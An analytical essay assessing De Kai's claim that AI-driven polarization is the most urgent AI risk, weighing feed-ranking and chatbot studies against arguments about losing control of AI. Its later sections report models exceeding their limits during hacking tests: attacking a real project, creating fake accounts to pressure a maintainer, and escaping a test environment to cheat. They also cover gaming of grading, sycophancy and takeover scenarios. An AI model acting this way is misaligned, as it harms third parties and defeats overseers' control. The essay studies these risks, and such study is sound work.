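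The accounts people followed help explain this lopsided result. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People new to the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists, and users who later leave it still see posts from accounts they followed while using it. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently from everyone else.

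The result supports De Kai's claim that a feed can change what people believe, in this case about a war, but not his claim that feeds make people hate each other. Republicans and independents seem to have changed their opinions while Democrats barely did, which would widen the gap between the parties on policy. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

Pushing hostile posts down the feed warms people toward their opponents, but replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed does not. This is probably because a chronological feed still shows everything that the people a user follows have posted, including their attacks on the other side. Experiments with chronological feeds test whether today's ranking is worse than no ranking, while Piccardi's and Stray's teams tested whether a different ranking could be better than today's. De Kai could be right that companies can build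 better feeds even if their current ones are not a main cause of the hostility.

### Bubbles and rabbit holes

The other mechanism De Kai describes is that feeds show people what they already believe. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that most of what active American users saw came from like-minded friends, pages and groups, although little of it was explicitly about politics or news. When the researchers substantially reduced like-minded content in people's feeds, their political attitudes did not change.

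YouTube is a better place to look for the kind of radicalization De Kai describes in the story of Caleb. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of the site and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each new one from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the last video and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

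The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Most effects on policy opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dislike of the other party did not change consistently either. The team also checked YouTube's real recommendations on these subjects and found that they did not become more extreme as a viewer kept watching. If anything, YouTube recommended slightly milder videos after extreme ones.

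This is good evidence that YouTube doesn't quickly radicalize ordinary viewers, but it is much less informative about someone like Caleb Cain, who had watched thousands of videos. The average session in the experiments lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019, after the period when Cain was watching.

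A more radical possibility is that social networks divide people whatever the algorithm does. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real American survey respondent. The users could post, repost and follow one another. They soon split by party, with about 92% of follows going to users on the same side. The researchers conclude that the problem may lie in the structure of social media, where people find new accounts to follow through emotional reposts.

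Half of each user's feed in this network consisted of popular posts from strangers. Choosing posts by popularity is a simple form of engagement ranking, so their description of the network as having no recommendation algorithm is not quite accurate. The stronger evidence comes from a variant that showed strangers' posts in chronological order. That network split just as much, and the most partisan users gained slightly more influence.

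Even so, the simulation recorded who followed whom, and people can follow only their own side without hating the other. It also assumes that language models imitate partisans faithfully. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users with language models and correctly predicted the direction of a human experiment's result, but that experiment measured how much people engaged with news. Nobody has shown that simulated users reliably predict how real people come to feel about their opponents.

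### From a few thousand users to a whole society

Most of these experiments changed a few people's feeds while everyone else's stayed the same. De Kai's claim is about what happens when billions of people use ranked feeds for years. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, explain why the experiments' results can differ from these larger, long-term effects.

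What people see on social media can affect how their friends behave. In one experiment, Facebook showed American users which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends.

Suppose, as a simple model, that a better ranking directly narrows the gap in people's feelings by 1.5 degrees, and that each degree of change in the people around someone moves that person by another *r* degrees. Those changes then affect others, so the total is 1.5 / (1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the total is 3 degrees. With a multiplier as large as the one in the voting experiment, it would be about 8.5 degrees, equal to about 14 years of the increase in the United States.

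Effects can also outlast their cause. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo by making long-time users stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Likewise, turning off a feed after a decade of use may not show how it affected people. Switching X's algorithm on changed users' opinions, but switching it off did not. It had no such one-way effect on hostility.

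None of this shows that the missing effects exist. In the model, *r* can be negative, because people may react against what their neighbours think or tire of it. If *r* is −0.5, the total falls to 1 degree. Nobody has measured *r* for feelings about political parties. The claim could also become untestable, since anyone could dismiss every disappointing experiment as too small or too short. A better response is to run different experiments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting whole clusters of connected users. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026), which is mainly about mental health, also proposes ways to check whether changing everyone's social media would do appreciably more than changing one person's.

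Researchers have also looked for large effects by comparing countries, and the results don't favour De Kai. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, first circulated in 2020 and later extended, the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. Dislike of opposing parties rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden, although people in all 12 took up the internet and social media. So feeds alone can't be enough to polarize a country. But national trends can't show whether feeds worsen polarization where politics is already bitter, or whether they slowed its decline elsewhere.

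### Chatbots

De Kai extends his argument to chatbots, and the evidence that chatbots can change minds is much stronger than the evidence that feeds can. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

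*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tests the kind of influence De Kai worries about most, the kind people don't notice. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The experiment covered only one policy, however, and a company that nudged hundreds of millions of users by 1 point in the same direction could still swing a close election.

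A chatbot can persuade people without dividing them, since giving everyone the same argument may bring their views closer together. Polarization is more likely if the chatbot tells each user that they were already right, which researchers call sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased.

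The flattering chatbots shifted people toward extreme views mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while their praise mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. These one-sided facts are close to what De Kai means by neginformation. The finding supports his account of omission better than anything in the experiments on feeds, but the study measured opinions immediately after brief conversations, not people's hostility toward their opponents.

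Chatbots can also give people evidence they are missing. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then answered each person's reasons with evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This adds to the evidence against the backfire effect.

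His hope that AI can build empathy has some direct support too. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, had pairs of people who disagreed about gun control talk online. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested more considerate ways for one person to phrase a message before sending it. The other person reported a better conversation and became more willing to respect opposing views, and neither side changed its position on guns. The assistant had these effects because researchers designed it to help people feel understood. A company that trains its chatbot on what users enjoy would push it toward flattery instead.

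## Whether this is the most urgent AI risk, and who should act

De Kai ranks division as the most urgent AI risk partly because it is already doing harm, while a machine takeover lies in the future. He also thinks division makes every other danger harder to handle, since people who don't understand each other can't agree on what to do. In his essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, he called reducing misunderstanding between cultures probably one of the most important things humanity can do to survive. He considers the best-known arguments about AI, over how fast to build it and how to align it with human goals, distractions from this problem.

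De Kai told Strike Graph that he had attended the Future of Life Institute's meetings of roughly 100 invited guests, one of which produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early statement on safe AI development. In the same interview, he granted that people have to think about the malevolent machines seen in films, but said that these also "distract us from very clear and present immediate dangers."

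### Aligned with whom?

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. De Kai asks which people and which goals. Voters and philosophers have never agreed on how to balance free speech against safety from harmful speech, or individual liberty against the collective good, and in 2023 even OpenAI's few leaders couldn't agree. He suspects that AI researchers overlook this because they are used to writing down a numerical objective and having a program maximize it.

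De Kai is right that no technical method can settle a political disagreement. But even if everyone agreed on the goals, engineers would still have to get a system to pursue them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this point in Toronto in November 2026. He said that getting a system to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

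Feeds have both problems. Companies chose engagement as the objective without asking users, which is De Kai's complaint. Engagement is also a poor stand-in for satisfaction, as Twitter users' ratings of their feeds showed. De Kai's main example of a harmful AI is therefore an alignment failure, and he has more in common with alignment researchers than his essay suggests.

### The case for putting loss of control first

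Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told the same Toronto audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that matter on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

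On a podcast the following week, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

The reasoning behind the warning is that training rewards high scores, which a system can get by gaming the grading instead of helping anyone. People can catch this as long as they understand what the system is doing. Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and said nobody knows how to keep such a system under control.

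Christiano's percentages are personal judgments, and no one can check them against past takeovers. He bases them partly on the speed of recent progress, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. He admits that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

There is now some direct evidence that models act against their operators' wishes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve data from a simulated network. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.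 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, so those nine runs are a poor guide to ordinary use. A follow-up study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, is more worrying. They replayed the test in simulation, and the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour, though less of it, in models from other companies.

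*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The three reviewers work with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report.

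That kind of reassurance goes out of date as models improve. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

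When De Kai published his ranking in June 2025, he could fairly contrast a harm already happening with a hypothetical one. That contrast is much weaker now, because on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the national security think tank CNAS, describes this as the first publicly known incident of its kind.

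De Kai can still reply that these failures have been small, while billions of people use ranked feeds every day. His ranking of the risks is reasonable if failures of control stay that small, but hard to defend if Christiano is even roughly right.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI could take over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations and laws adapt slowly no matter how fast AI research advances. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of accident and misuse. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, the loss of social trust and damage to democracy matter far more than takeover scenarios.

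This is close to De Kai's ranking, but he can't easily use their reasons. He told Strike Graph that nothing in a million years of evolution has put humanity under the kind of pressure that AI does now, and he objects to people who call AI just a tool.

The incidents of July 2026 partly fit the idea that AI is a normal technology. Better containment is an ordinary engineering remedy, and the UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. But slow adoption offers less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest if the trouble starts in a laboratory, before any customer has adopted the model.

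### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

De Kai's complaint about distraction is common. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues that society should address more urgent harms first, especially since researchers have limited resources.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about AI's existential risk makes people care less about its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the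 later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms did not fall, and rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

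In the second experiment, however, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence that frightened readers do not forget about present harms. However, participants could rate every danger highly, while legislatures and foundations have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle how talk of extinction affects funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts.

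To show distraction at that level, De Kai would need evidence that talk of extinction shifted attention or money, and that present harms received less as a result. He offers no such evidence, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds it missing from the usual versions of the argument too. For example, critics blame talk of extinction for the surge in AI investment, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk.

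### Are the two dangers rivals?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term AI risks, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one connection, arguing that the social harms of existing systems can worsen other threats to humanity's survival.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed this into a general distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for its goal. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, which weaken institutions and trust until some shock causes a collapse that society can't recover from. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, where no single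 emission does much damage.

Her example is set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and insecure devices have weakened societies by the time a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts then grow into wars.

De Kai's argument has the same structure, with hyperpolarization weakening society and hyperweaponization supplying the shock. Kasirzadeh's distinction gives him a good answer to anyone who thinks a gradual social harm can't be an existential risk.

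It doesn't make the danger more probable, though. Her scenario is a thought experiment. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's societies are much more interconnected, pointing to how quickly COVID-19 spread disruption around the world. But the world recovered, so the example is better evidence that disruption can spread quickly than that a collapse would be permanent.

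Division could also make loss of control more likely. Christiano said in one of his Toronto lectures that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies or "play off humans with conflicting goals" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If officials tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. A public that already distrusts its government would presumably be easier to confuse. This is probably the best argument De Kai could make to someone who fears a takeover, and it comes from Christiano, who ranks loss of control above division as a danger.

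If each danger feeds the other, asking which is more "urgent" mixes up several questions. Division is plainly happening now on a larger scale, but a takeover would be worse. Deciding where the next hour or dollar would do the most good also requires knowing how much that effort would change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takeover would cause 100 units of harm, and that a year of work on controlling AI cuts the chance of a takeover by a tenth. Suppose also that a year of work on feeds cuts that chance by a twentieth, because a less divided public is harder to turn against itself, and prevents 0.2 units of the harm that division causes directly.

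| Chance of a takeover (invented) | Harm prevented by work on control | Harm prevented by work on feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The best use of the year changes at 4 per cent, which is between the two figures Christiano mentioned for the next twelve months. The assumption about how much calmer feeds would help prevent a takeover is also generous, given how little the largest reranking experiment changed people's feelings. If they didn't help at all, the best use would change at 2 per cent.

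Even then, people with different skills should do different work. A political scientist who knows how to rerank a feed may have little to offer on containing an AI model that hacks. Kasirzadeh recommends governing the two kinds of risk separately, with central oversight of the most advanced systems and a network of regulators who watch for smaller harms building up in their own sectors.

### What users can do

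De Kai asks ordinary users to help by changing how they behave online. In a passage from his book that Georgetown University quotes, he tells them to click more on stories that explain other cultures or take a contrasting perspective, and to like and share respectful, fact-based discussions instead of insults.

A reviewer of the book objected in April 2026 that users don't have a parent's power. Parents control a child's early environment and take responsibility for the result, whereas users get a system that engineers have already designed and trained. On this view, the developers are the parents, and users who click carefully only limit their own exposure.

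De Kai had already given a reply of sorts at Georgetown, where he said, "We are the training data." He argued that people remain the role models whose behaviour the systems learn from, whatever he achieves with regulators or with colleagues at technology companies.

This is true, but the earlier invented feed shows how little influence it gives users. The angry post scored 0.75 and the neighbour's garden photo 0.30. If the platform ranks posts by the average user's behaviour, 60 per cent of users would have to stop clicking on or replying to the angry post before the garden photo came first. The company could get the same result overnight by giving replies less weight.

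Real feeds are personalized, so a user who ignores angry posts will probably see fewer of them without anyone else's help. That is a good reason to follow De Kai's advice, but the people most attached to angry posts are the least likely to do so. Users' feedback can also make a system worse, as their preference for sycophantic chatbots shows.

De Kai also claims that this is the last generation of humans to parent AIs. That weakens his reply further, because it implies that influence is shifting from users to the companies that run the laboratories.

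### What companies and governments can do

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some of the openness De Kai wants about how companies' systems choose what people see. Online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Every year, they must assess whether their systems endanger elections or public debate, and they must reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

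The law requires less than De Kai wants. A platform can disclose that it counts replies without publishing the weight it gives them, and in the invented feed that weight decided which post came first. The feed without profiling may not reduce hostility much either, since experiments with chronological feeds found no change in how people felt about their opponents. The duty to reduce risks has more potential because it could lead a platform to change the ranking most people use.

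Enforcement has only begun to reach recommender systems. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender systems to include a planned switch to a system based on the chatbot Grok. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalized recommendations among other features. That case is about compulsive use, which is not De Kai's main concern.

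More broadly, De Kai proposes slowing down AI that divides people and speeding up AI that helps them understand each other. In The Salt Lake Tribune, he gives the example of slowing down an algorithm that lines up one conspiracy theory post after another. Such systems have been running for years, so slowing them down means changing or withdrawing them. Someone also has to decide what counts as divisive. The reranking experiments show that software can identify hostile posts well enough to move them down a feed, but a government with the power to order this could use it against its critics.

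The proposal works best for systems that do one job, such as translating a text or ranking posts. It is much harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the same model can translate a speech, write propaganda and break into a computer. A company can't speed up development of the useful abilities without also speeding up the dangerous ones. The overall pace of development therefore matters a great deal for these models, and De Kai is wrong to call "speed versus safety" a red herring in their case. Constantin reports Christiano's estimate that fixing the laboratories' security would take at least months and possibly a year, which a company racing to release its next model may not have.

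The remedy closest to De Kai's own work is AI that translates between outlooks as well as languages. One of his research projects fact-checks a text and then rephrases it to reduce readers' implicit biases. He told Strike Graph that he wants AI to help people switch quickly between ways of seeing an issue, much as Google Maps makes up for his poor sense of direction.

The experiment in which an AI assistant suggested more considerate messages about gun control gives this idea some support. But people in that experiment could see each suggestion before deciding what to send. A system that rewrites the news before anyone reads it would be an algorithmic censor by De Kai's own definition, because the reader may never see what it removed. Showing the original beside the new version, with the changes marked, would let readers judge the system's choices.
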